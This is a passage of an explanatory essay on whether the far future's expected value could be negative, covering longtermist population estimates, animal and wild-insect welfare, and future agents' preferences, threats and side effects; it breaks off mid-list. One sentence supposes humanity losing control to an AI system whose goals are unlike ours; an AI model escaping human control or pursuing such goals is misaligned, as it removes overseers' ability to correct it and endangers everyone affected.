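# Whether the far future's expected value could be negative, and how to act when a good outcome is unlikely

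## What the expected value of the future means

The expected value of the future is an estimate of how good or bad the future will be, averaged over the ways history might go and weighted by how likely each is. Philosophers use it mainly to work out how much humanity's survival matters. It is central to longtermism, which *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today.

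Many longtermist arguments for reducing the risk of human extinction assume that the future will be good on balance. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, recalls that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit closed the last book he published in his lifetime by asking whether the good in history would be enough to outweigh the bad. Parfit leaned towards yes, but claimed only that our descendants might make the future very good. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people. They disagree about the sign of the future, that is, whether its expected value is higher or lower if humanity survives than if humanity dies out.

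### Value, credence and expected value

"Value" here means how good or bad an outcome is from an impartial point of view, and an outcome is a complete history of the world. The histories being compared all share the actual past, so they can differ in value only because of what happens next. Mogensen asks about human survival, but he considers every being that matters morally, including animals and possible digital minds.

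Valuing a whole history requires a rule for combining the lives in it. On the total view, a history's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. An extra happy life therefore makes the history better, an extra miserable life makes it worse, and equal amounts of happiness and misery cancel out.

Asymmetric views give bad lives or suffering more weight than an equal amount of good. They range from moderate versions, on which it takes several units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, to negative utilitarianism, on which the outcome with more suffering is always worse.

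A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow can check that number against weather records, but there are no comparable records for checking credences about the next million years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede that there is little objective guidance on the key probabilities, though they think some credences are still clearly unreasonable.

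Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 0.1 chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of 5 lives. By that standard it is better than a rescue that is certain to save 4, even though nine times out of ten it saves nobody. Choosing by expected value is an application of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The same entry lists four main challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. All four become pressing when the whole future is at stake.

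### How large the future might be

Greaves and MacAskill use "the far future" to mean everything more than about 100 years after a decision. Almost all future time falls in that period. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, it has more than 200,000 years left. The Earth should stay habitable for humans for roughly a billion years, and the last ordinary stars will form trillions of years from now.

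Greaves and MacAskill convert durations into numbers of people using scenarios from *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021). The number of lives in each scenario is its duration multiplied by the number of lives civilisation could support per century.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, typical mammalian lifespan | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
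| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

For comparison, Newberry cites an estimate that around 100 billion (10¹¹) people have lived so far. Even the smallest scenario has a thousand times as many people.

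The expected number of future lives is an average over scenarios like these, so scenarios with very many lives dominate it. A 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a credence of just 0.01% that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to it. For this reason Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, which they adopt as their main figure. They recognize the worry that their argument then depends entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also run it with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

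The stakes look large on any of these numbers. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a million lives in expectation. With 10²⁴, it is worth ten quadrillion (10¹⁶).

The choice of estimate still matters in comparisons of cost-effectiveness. Greaves and MacAskill consider a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems, which they assume would cut a 1-in-22,000 risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. Every $100 would then add 200 million future lives on the main estimate but only 0.02 on the restricted one, slightly fewer than the 0.025 lives that $100 of antimalarial bednets saves.

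All of these figures count lives without measuring whether those lives are good or bad. To conclude that a future with many people would have great value, Greaves and MacAskill add the premise that people will on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare". On the total view, the conclusion about extinction depends on this premise. If average welfare were below zero, a future with 10²⁴ lives would be a disaster, and more lives would make it worse. Later in the paper, they return to the premise but, instead of defending it, point out that one can try to improve a long future whether or not it starts out better than nothing.

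### An example with three outcomes

Take a future that can go in only three ways. Humanity dies out with probability 0.2, and that outcome has value 0. A good future, worth +10, has probability 0.5. A bad future, worth −x, has probability 0.3. The expected value is

0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−x) = 5 − 0.3x.

The expected value, 5 − 0.3x, is zero when x is about 16.7. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good (x = 10), the expected value is +2. If it is twice as bad (x = 20), the expected value is −1.

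The good future is more likely than the bad one throughout, but the sign of the expected value also depends on how bad the bad future would be. The point at which it becomes negative varies with the theory of value. If someone doubles the weight of everything in the bad future and leaves the good one unchanged, the expected value is negative once x passes 8.3.

### Three quantities that people run together

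"The value of the future" can mean the value of the future given survival, the difference in value between survival and extinction, or the value of a particular act that affects the future. People often mistake an argument about one of these for an argument about another.

The value of the future given survival excludes the extinction outcome and rescales the other probabilities. In the example, survival has probability 0.8, so given survival, the good future has probability 0.625 and the bad one 0.375. The expected value given survival is therefore 6.25 − 0.375x. When x = 10, this is 2.5, compared with 2 when extinction is included. Mogensen uses "the value of the future" in this conditional sense. By survival, he means getting past some chosen date, which may be near, and how long humanity lasts after that date remains uncertain.

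The sign depends on the difference in value between survival and extinction. This difference equals the value given survival only if extinction is worth exactly 0, and it need not be. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to kill distantly related animals too, so their lives, good or bad, would continue. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-run future, gives further reasons to doubt that extinction is worth 0. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out, and about as likely as not that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nothing from Earth did.

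Suppose that extinction in the example leaves behind a world worth +2. Survival is then the better prospect only if 6.25 − 0.375x is greater than 2, which means x must be below about 11.3. At x = 15, the future given survival is worth +0.625, which is good on balance but worse than the +2 world that extinction would leave. If the world without humans were worth −2, survival would be the better prospect for any x below 22.

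*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because this is a difference in value, it requires no zero point. It also excludes things that would happen anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet.

The value of an act depends on which probabilities it changes and by how much. In the example with extinction at 0 and x = 20, an act that moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, without changing how likely survival is to go well, has an expected value of 0.01 × (−1.25), or −0.0125. An act that moves one point from the bad future to the good one has an expected value of 0.01 × 30, or +0.3. So an act can have positive expected value even when the future's expected value is negative.

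A positive expected value and a huge future population also don't make every reduction in risk enormously valuable. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) examines a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines Earth supporting a billion people for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. Bostrom infers that lowering the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad replies that this holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in those ten million centuries. With a constant risk r per century, the chance of lasting the whole time is (1 − r)^10,000,000. Lowering the cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸ would make that chance at least 10⁻⁸, which requires r to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20%. People alive now can reduce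 the risk in this century and the next few, but they can probably do very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

Background risk shrinks the value of an act further, because someone saved from one catastrophe may die in another. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, it can expect to get safely through only about four more. At ten billion lives per century, that is 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives, compared with 10¹⁴ in the restricted estimate. Thorstad applies the point to an earlier cost-effectiveness model of biosecurity spending. In one version of that model, each year of life saved costs $31 to $1,600. With a 20% background risk, the range becomes $12,500 to $625,000, and if the spending reduces risk only in the present century, it becomes $60,000 to $3.1 million.

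Thorstad assumes the total view and does not dispute that the future's expected value is positive, but he argues that the benefit of preventing extinction is smaller than others claim. His figures depend on the risk staying high. If humanity may soon pass through a dangerous period into lasting safety, the expected value is again very large. For example, a 1% credence in a safe future of 10¹⁴ lives adds 10¹² lives to the expected total. Much of the disagreement about the value of preventing extinction is therefore about how likely lasting safety is.

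### Two meanings of "winning"

When people ask whether humanity will win, or make it, they may mean whether it will survive or whether it will have a good future. In the example, the chance of survival is 0.8 and the chance of a good future is 0.5. An act can raise one without changing the other. If an act shifts ten percentage points of probability from extinction to the bad future, the chance of survival rises to 0.9, the chance of a good future stays at 0.5, and the expected value falls by 0.1x.

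Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a scenario in which humanity survives for a long time but has no good future. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano erupts and kills everyone. Most of the damage was done when the regime took hold, long before the extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe by the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and keep "extinction risk" as a separate, plainer term.

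On some views, the future could also go well without humans. Greaves argues that, from an impartial standpoint, it need not be a catastrophe if another species, or beings that humans had made, replaced *Homo sapiens*, so long as the successors were intelligent and sentient and their lives went well. Someone who cares about conserving humanity as it is would disagree.

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats surviving and flourishing as separate goals and compares how much each could be improved. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then add 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would add 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. He is less sure that anyone knows how to achieve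 the second improvement, so he claims only that the two goals are of comparable priority.

The comparison depends on the future having positive expected value. Forethought's version of the model multiplies the probability of survival by the expected value given survival, with the explicit assumption that the second factor is positive. If that factor were negative, a higher chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future.

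The two factors may also depend on each other. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one; the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Before anything happens, the expected value given survival is 10%. Suppose that someone then averts a catastrophe. Catastrophes are far more common in badly run worlds, so the probability that this world is badly run rises to 95%, and the expected value of the saved future drops to 1.9%.

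## Extrapolating from the lives lived today

The most direct way to estimate whether future lives will be good on average is to judge whether the lives of beings alive now are good on balance, then estimate the total if there were vastly more of them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) start this way in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* before they turn to other arguments. They adopt the total view, imagine humanity roughly as it is now settling space, and assume for the moment that the universe would otherwise stay empty, so that extinction has a value of 0.

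The calculation starts with a count of each kind of being. Each kind then gets a weight, since an hour of a beetle's life may matter less than an hour of a person's, and a judgement about whether its average life is good or bad. The total is the sum, over all kinds, of

number × weight × average welfare.

The last step is to project these figures into the future. Because the three figures are multiplied together, a very numerous kind of being can make the total negative even if its weight is tiny and its average life is only slightly bad.

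### Numbers and weights

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the number of farmed land animals at three to four times the human population, and farmed fish at about thirteen times. For every human there are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion wild insects and spiders, according to estimates they take from the writer Brian Tomasik.

The figure for farmed land animals is fairly accurate. Thornton (2019), writing for the World Economic Forum, gives 19 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cows and a billion each of sheep and pigs alive at any one time, or about three animals per person. For vertebrates as a whole, Browning and Veit (2025), in *Longtermism and Animals*, use a figure of over 100,000 per human, ten times Tomasik's, with nearly all of them in the ocean. They also write that almost 75% of land vertebrates live on farms, but they seem to have divided the roughly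 73 billion land animals that farmers kill each year by the 100 billion land vertebrates alive at one moment. With Thornton's count of living animals, the share is under a quarter.

The weights are harder to check. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest weighting an animal's welfare by how conscious it is, or by how confident one can be that it is conscious, with brain mass, neuron count or mental abilities as a proxy. MacAskill has proposed using neuron counts. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* gives his figures as 80 billion neurons for a human, 200 million for a chicken and 50,000 for a beetle. Weighting by the square root of the neuron count keeps the ranking but shrinks the gaps between species.

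| Animal | Neurons | How many equal one human, by neuron count | How many equal one human, by square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 200 million | 400 | 20 |
| Beetle | 50,000 | 1.6 million | about 1,265 |

Neither rule is well supported. *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that people who use neuron counts generally assume some morally relevant property grows in proportion to them, though it could grow in other ways. Animals also need neurons to run their bodies, so a bigger animal can have more neurons without having richer experiences. Browning and Veit also find neuron weighting unconvincing. They think animals would outweigh humans by several orders of magnitude unless each animal were given an implausibly low weight.

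That may be true of all animals together, but it depends on the wild ones. According to the figures in Reason, humans have thirty times as many neurons as all farmed animals, including fish. Wild fish alone have more neurons than humans do.

### Human lives

Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that human welfare is positive today. In nearly every country they cite, well over half of people describe themselves as very happy or rather happy, and a US study that asked people about their mood at moments during the day found an average of 65 out of 100. They also mention that suicide accounts for only 1.7% of US deaths, but recognize that this is weak evidence. Someone whose life is bad may stay alive for the sake of their children or from fear that an attempt would leave them disabled.

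More recent data are mixed. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin et al., 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, compares how people in 136 countries rated their lives in 2006–2010 and in 2023–2025. Ratings rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41, but among Western industrial countries they fell significantly in fifteen and rose significantly in only four. People still report positive emotions twice as often as negative ones, though negative emotions have become more common in every region of the world.

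These surveys don't directly measure whether a life is worth living. Respondents place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and no rung marks the point where a life becomes worse than nothing. The emotion questions are yes-or-no questions about laughter, enjoyment, learning something interesting, worry, sadness and anger, so mild worry counts as much as terror, and physical pain doesn't count at all. The data are good evidence that most people have more pleasant experiences than unpleasant ones. But they can't rule out that the worst-off people suffer intensely enough to outweigh the moderate happiness of the majority, a possibility Brauner and Grosse-Holz raise themselves.

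### Animal lives

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think farmed animals' lives are probably bad on average. They put the share of farmed animals on factory farms at 93%. Voronoi's *More land animals than ever before are slaughtered for meat* (2025) gives a figure of 99% for livestock in the United States. Farmed animals usually have enough food and water, and breeding has made them calmer than their wild relatives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz weigh these advantages against confinement so tight that many animals can barely move for weeks, self-mutilation, and bodies that grow faster than their joints can bear.

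Much of the verdict depends on broiler chickens, which farmers raise for meat. Chickens make up about 73.8 billion of the 78.7 billion land animals killed for meat each year, according to UN figures on the British campaign group Viva!'s page *Number of animals killed*. Experts disagree about how good broilers' lives are. *Compassion by the Pound*, a book cited by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, rates the lives of broilers, beef cattle and dairy cows as positive, but those of caged laying hens and pigs as negative. Browning and Veit describe broilers as often lame and living in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each. They think it highly likely that many farmed animals, perhaps most, experience more suffering than enjoyment.

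For wild animals, it is uncertain even whether average welfare is positive or negative. Those who argue that it is negative point out that in many species an animal lays thousands of eggs, but on average only a couple of its offspring survive to breed. Most of the rest die young, from hunger, disease or predators, with little time for pleasure. If each of those short lives counts, bad lives greatly outnumber good ones. Browning and Veit accept that suffering in the wild is widespread but doubt that it outweighs the good. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a critical reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz by five people who describe themselves as new to the subject, lists some reasons for doubt. People may project human feelings onto animals, death by predation takes up little of a long-lived animal's life, and nobody has a good objective measure of the intensity of animals' pleasure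 or pain.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say the welfare of wild animals is very unclear, but they think the total is probably negative on most views of this kind. Much depends on whether an insect that dies soon after hatching can suffer.

### Why the weighting changes the sign

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put these judgements into a mathematical model of a future in which humanity settles space. Total welfare is positive when they weight beings by neuron count, because happy humans dominate the sum, but negative when they weight by the square root of neuron count, because suffering wild animals then dominate.

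Weighting minds by the square root of their neuron count, rather than by the count itself, favours small brains. Suppose a hundred small brains each have a hundredth as many neurons as one large brain. By neuron count, the small brains together have the same weight as the large one. By square root, each has a tenth of the large one's weight, so together they have ten times its weight. The larger the share of tiny animals in a population, the more the square root increases its total weight.

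A simplified version with only humans and insects shows where the sign of the total changes. Suppose a human life is worth +1, every insect counts as a beetle from the table, and insects' lives are as bad, per unit of weight, as human lives are good. With n insects per human, the total per human is 1 − n/1,600,000 if lives are weighted by neuron count and 1 − n/1,265 if they are weighted by its square root. At 100,000 insects per human, the totals are about +0.94 and −78. The two weightings give opposite signs whenever there are between 1,265 and 1.6 million insects per human.

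There are at least 100 million insects per human today. At that ratio, even weighting by neuron count gives a total of about −61.5 per human, so that choice of weighting is not enough by itself to make the future look good. There must also be far fewer insects per human in the future, or their lives must be much closer to neutral. If insect lives are only 1% as bad as human lives are good, the total at 100 million insects per human is +0.375 by neuron count and about −790 by the square root of neuron count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they have low confidence in several of their inputs, including the moral weight of insects, their welfare, their future numbers relative to humans, and the chance that humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives. Changing these could flip the sign again.

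Farmed chickens make much less difference. There are about 2.4 per person, and together they count as 0.006 of a human when weighted by neuron count, or 0.12 when weighted by its square root. Even with the square-root weighting, chicken lives would have to be more than eight times as bad, per unit of weight, as human lives are good to cancel out the human total.

### Historical progress and historical harms

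An estimate based only on lives today ignores how those lives are changing. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) sets out the optimistic argument from past trends before criticizing it. Life expectancy has risen, far more people have clean water and enough food, and fewer children die of infectious disease. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has also declined. Moral attitudes may have improved too. The philosopher Peter Singer describes an expanding "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests people take into account, which has grown from the tribe towards all of humanity. Since many atrocities began with the exclusion of some group, a wider circle should mean fewer atrocities. If projecting a trend is usually better than guessing, these trends are a reason to expect a good future.

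Nearly all of this evidence is about humans. In a footnote, Kruus raises the possibility that total welfare has not risen at all, because of the suffering of other beings. Voronoi reports that livestock numbers have surged since 1961, over the decades when human lives improved most clearly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that there is little hard evidence for the expanding circle beyond striking examples such as the abolition of slavery.

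Pessimists also extrapolate from this record, arguing that greater wealth and technical skill let people do more of what they want, including things that harm beings who cannot resist or bargain. Factory farming is the main example, and *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* suggests that people a hundred years ago probably couldn't have imagined suffering on that scale. Later technologies might do the same to some other powerless group.

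Optimists can reply that few people want animals to suffer, and that the suffering in factory farming is a side effect of the demand for cheap meat. If plant-based or lab-grown meat becomes cheaper, the harm could end even if people's values change little. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think animal farming will more likely than not shrink substantially or stop, for both moral and economic reasons, though they note that meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years.

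The global trend shows no sign yet of reversing. Rethink Priorities' *Forecasting Farmed Animal Numbers in 2033* projects that farmers could slaughter almost 6 trillion animals in 2033, about four times as many as in 2023, and that the number alive at any time will double. About 95% of the animals slaughtered would be invertebrates, such as shrimps, mealworms and black soldier fly larvae. How alarming this is depends on the moral weights used, since weighting by neuron count makes trillions of larvae matter very little. A ten-year forecast also says little about the next thousand years, but this one is evidence against the view that animal farming is already ending. Browning and Veit add that farming may help keep the moral circle from expanding, because it sustains the attitudes that exclude animals.

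The record of progress is a better guide to the future than the record of harm if most future beings will be people who can advocate for themselves, and a worse one if most will be in the position of farmed animals.

### Whether settlers would take nature with them

The extrapolation also assumes that settling space would multiply something like present conditions. This is plausible enough for humans if they remain biological, but for wild animals it depends on how people settle.

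Browning and Veit suggest that animals might spread because new settlements farm them for easy protein, or because settlers terraform planets, giving them ecosystems like the Earth's. Terraforming could start with only a few animals, because any flourishing ecosystem soon contains a great many. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect fewer animals per human than today, even with terraforming. People might instead live in sealed habitats and grow only plants. If those habitats held fewer than 1,265 insects per person, the two-species total would be positive under both weightings. On a terraformed planet with as many insects per person as the Earth, the total would return to −61.5.

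*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* estimates how many people it would take to balance the animals alive now. After adjusting for each kind of animal's probability of sentience and moral weight, it puts the animal population at 15,000 to 5.2 million times the human one. For humans to carry equal weight, there would have to be between 120 trillion and 43 quadrillion of them, but the Earth's population may level off at about 11 billion. Newberry's scenario for a settled Solar System, with 10¹⁹ lives per century, would easily exceed that range, provided the settlers left most of the animals behind.

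Someone who believes that wild animals' lives are bad on average has some reason to favour human survival if humanity stays on Earth, and a reason to fear it if humanity terraforms other planets. Wild animals on Earth would outlive humanity in most extinction scenarios, so their suffering counts against human survival only if humans add to it. So far, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe, humanity's main effect has been to reduce wild populations by destroying habitat. The critical reply assumes that humans have cut insect numbers by 10%, or 10¹⁷ insects, which is about 14 million for each person, but it treats this estimate as very uncertain. Browning and Veit mention that a warmer climate could let insects spread further north and south.

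Digital minds are a more basic problem for the method. Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave them out and admit that this may be too simple, because a civilization capable of interstellar travel would probably be very different from ours. By Newberry's figures, a Milky Way with digital minds would hold a billion times as many lives as one without them. We can't learn what those lives would be like by studying the lives of people, chickens or beetles. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that it is unclear whether the extrapolated future has positive or negative value, and they base their more hopeful estimate on what future agents are likely to want.

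## Arguing from what future agents will want

Whoever runs a future civilisation will want some things more than others, even if that civilisation contains nothing like today's people, chickens or beetles. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use this to estimate the future's value without predicting exactly who will live in it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Future agents will have powerful tools for shaping the world to suit their preferences.
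2. Many of their preferences will concern how the world goes for others as well as for themselves.
3. Those preferences are much less likely to be the opposite of ours than to agree with them or to concern things we don't care about.
4. So future agents will deliberately create more good than bad, and the side effects of their actions probably won't outweigh the difference.

"Ours" here means the preferences that people today would have after ideal reflection, which might involve learning more facts or spending a very long time on moral philosophy. Powerful tools make it easier to help people, since someone who finds an injured stranger can now phone for an ambulance, but they also make it easier to do harm. Because the tools themselves favour neither, the argument depends on what future agents want.

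### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed preferences

Brauner and Grosse-Holz place future agents' preferences on a spectrum from parallel to ours, through orthogonal, to opposed (they write "anti-parallel"). Suppose we would, on reflection, want as many happy lives as possible. An agent who wants the same has parallel preferences. An agent who only wants to carve large prime numbers into asteroids has orthogonal preferences, and one who wants as many miserable lives as possible has opposed preferences.

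One argument is that future agents are unlikely to have preferences opposed to ours, because preferences can differ in a vast number of ways and very few of those differences are exact reversals. But the same reasoning makes close agreement unlikely too. If future preferences were random, agreement and opposition would be equally rare, and the value of what future agents deliberately brought about would average about zero. The argument works only if there is some reason to expect their preferences to lean towards ours.

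Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two reasons for optimism about what future agents will want. First, they judge that the large majority of what people now want for others is benign, although sadism, hatred and vengefulness exist. Second, they think that future agents who care about moral reflection will be better placed to do it than we are. Such agents will probably be more intelligent, and they will have more time, more philosophy to draw on, and perhaps machines that let them feel what another creature feels. If people today would reach similar conclusions under those conditions, their considered preferences should overlap with those of future agents, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz find it hard to estimate by how much.

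### Agents who do not reflect, or do not agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to expect less overlap. People with very different moral views now agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once people had plenty of them, they would turn to what they valued for its own sake, and they might no longer agree. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants might see little value in that, because a person in that state has hardly any wants left.

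People may also not care what they would conclude on reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, but buy the present anyway. Forethought expects this attitude to persist even when people have superintelligent AI advisers. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to implement it rather than whether it is wrong.

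Wealth might make people more generous, since it becomes harder to find selfish uses for each extra dollar. Forethought gives this argument some weight, but the evidence from billionaires is discouraging. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish desires may also have no limit, since a person could want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more happy copies of themselves.

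Selection pressure could weaken concern for others even if most people start out with it, because agents who spend resources on others may lose ground to agents who don't. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this possibility and still expect a considerable share of future preferences to concern others. Forethought describes a kind of selection that would favour altruists. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so people with their values could come to control a growing share of the world's wealth. But saving rewards patience whatever its purpose, so a patient egoist or fanatic would gain just as much from it.

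In other scenarios, nobody with human values is in control. Humanity might lose control to an AI system whose goals are nothing like ours, or the goals of digital minds might drift quickly because no biological brain constrains them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the resulting preferences to be mostly orthogonal to ours. Such agents would intentionally create little good or evil, so the value of their future would depend mainly on side effects.

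### Side effects on powerless beings

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly confident that powerful future agents will have good lives, because these agents will use their tools for their own benefit, and a civilisation that has survived long enough to settle space is probably good at cooperating.

They are less confident about the beings those agents use. These might include farmed animals, insects released to help terraform a planet, digital workers, and simulated minds made for experiments or entertainment. If digital minds can be conscious, such beings could vastly outnumber the agents in charge. Like today's farmed animals, they could do little to defend themselves, and Forethought points out that a designer could make digital workers that never complained.

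If the agents in charge are indifferent to these beings, much depends on how good or bad the beings' lives are by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the default may be negative for animals, because evolution may have made suffering more intense than pleasure. An animal can lose all its future offspring in one careless moment, but no single meal or mating could gain it nearly as much, so it makes sense for injury to hurt more than food pleases. Designed minds needn't have this bias. Nobody knows what their default would be, but makers with even a little concern for them would presumably prefer them to be happy.

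Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main reply to the worry about side effects is about minds designed to be extremely happy or extremely miserable. A digital worker is designed to do a job, and its feelings are incidental. A mind designed only for happiness could produce far more of it. Suppose such a mind produces 1,000 times as much happiness as a digital worker produces suffering from the same resources. If 99.9% of resources go to mildly suffering workers and 0.1% to blissful minds, happiness and suffering roughly cancel out. If the blissful minds' share rises to 1%, happiness outweighs suffering by about ten to one.

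Minds designed for suffering could have an equally large effect. In the second case, diverting another 1% of resources to minds whose suffering is as intense as the blissful minds' happiness would wipe out the surplus. So the argument still requires that people rarely create suffering on purpose. It also requires that extreme suffering doesn't count for much more than extreme happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognize that many people would dispute this.

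### Sadism and threats

Few people want strangers to suffer for its own sake, so if power is widely spread, few resources should go to sadistic projects. But if one ruler or a small group controls everything, the proportion of sadists in the population is a poor guide, because rulers aren't a random sample. Narcissistic people may be more likely to seek absolute power, and holding it for a very long time could change anyone. A single sadistic ruler with advanced technology could do more harm than all the sadists in an open society.

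Threats are a harder problem for the optimist, because they can lead to deliberate harm even if nobody has opposed preferences. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. She doesn't want animals to suffer, and makes the threat only because Bob cares about them. In a civilisation that could easily create digital minds, a similar threat might involve vast numbers of them.

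If Bob gives in, the animals are safe, but he has lost resources that he would have used well. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose a lot this way. If Bob refuses, Alice may carry out the threat to show that she means it. Suppose that resources spent on carrying out threats do ten times as much harm as other resources do good. Threats then cancel out all the good once they take up about 9% of resources. If they do a hundred times as much harm, about 1% is enough.

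There are some reasons to expect less damage than this. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, and agents who commit themselves in advance to ignoring threats give others little reason to make them. Forethought is unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. It also notes that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could make them more common. If nobody prevents them, the future could "even end up worse than nothing", according to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

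Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention strategic motives for creating suffering, but don't think these motives change the overall answer. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most, though not an overwhelming majority, of views on which welfare is what matters, and negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bad things. They seem too confident that deliberate effects will be good, given how little anyone knows about threats. Even if they are right that few agents will have opposed preferences, agents might still often act as if they had them.

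### The best and worst futures compared

MacAskill makes a related argument in chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks the worst possible futures are more bad than the best are good, but that the best are more likely. His reason is that people often produce good things simply because they want them, whereas most bad things are side effects of something else. For example, a person buys ice cream because they like it, but undergoes a painful operation in spite of the pain. MacAskill judges that the difference in likelihood outweighs the difference in value, and concludes that there is some reason to think the future's expected value is positive.

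An argument about people's intentions supports the claim that the best future is more likely than the worst, but it doesn't show that the best future is likely enough to make up for how bad the worst would be.

Critics also object that almost all the probability lies between the two extremes, in futures where agents devote few resources to making lives very good or very bad. Suppose the best future has a probability of 1% and a value of +100, and the worst has a probability of 0.05% and a value of −1,000. Together they add 0.5 to the expected value. If every other future is worth −1, perhaps because settlers spread wild animals whose lives are slightly bad, the total falls to about −0.49. If every other future is worth +1 instead, the total is about +1.49, so in this example the futures between the extremes determine the sign.

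Agnostics reply that nobody can say which extreme is more likely. MacAskill infers what future people will want from what people want now, but everyone in recorded history has had much the same kind of brain, and technology may change that. If people modify their minds to feel less anxiety and become more impulsive as a side effect, then more impulsive people will choose the next changes, and they may do things their ancestors would have thought reckless. After thousands of rounds, today's intentions might be no guide at all. A world government could perhaps forbid such changes, but it would need enormous power, and good people would have to control it indefinitely. On this view, present psychology is a reliable guide to what future people will want only if technology stagnates.

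This reply weakens the case for optimism without supporting pessimism, since a long series of unpredictable changes is no more likely to end in cruelty than in kindness. The reply is also weaker if people make the most lasting decisions fairly soon, while their minds are still much like ours.

### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the best futures are much harder to reach than they look. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and "near-best" if it is worth more than 0.9.

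They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has given way to bargaining, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Many people would regard this as close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways in which it could still miss most of what was possible:

- It might be too small. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because there are about 20 billion galaxies within reach.
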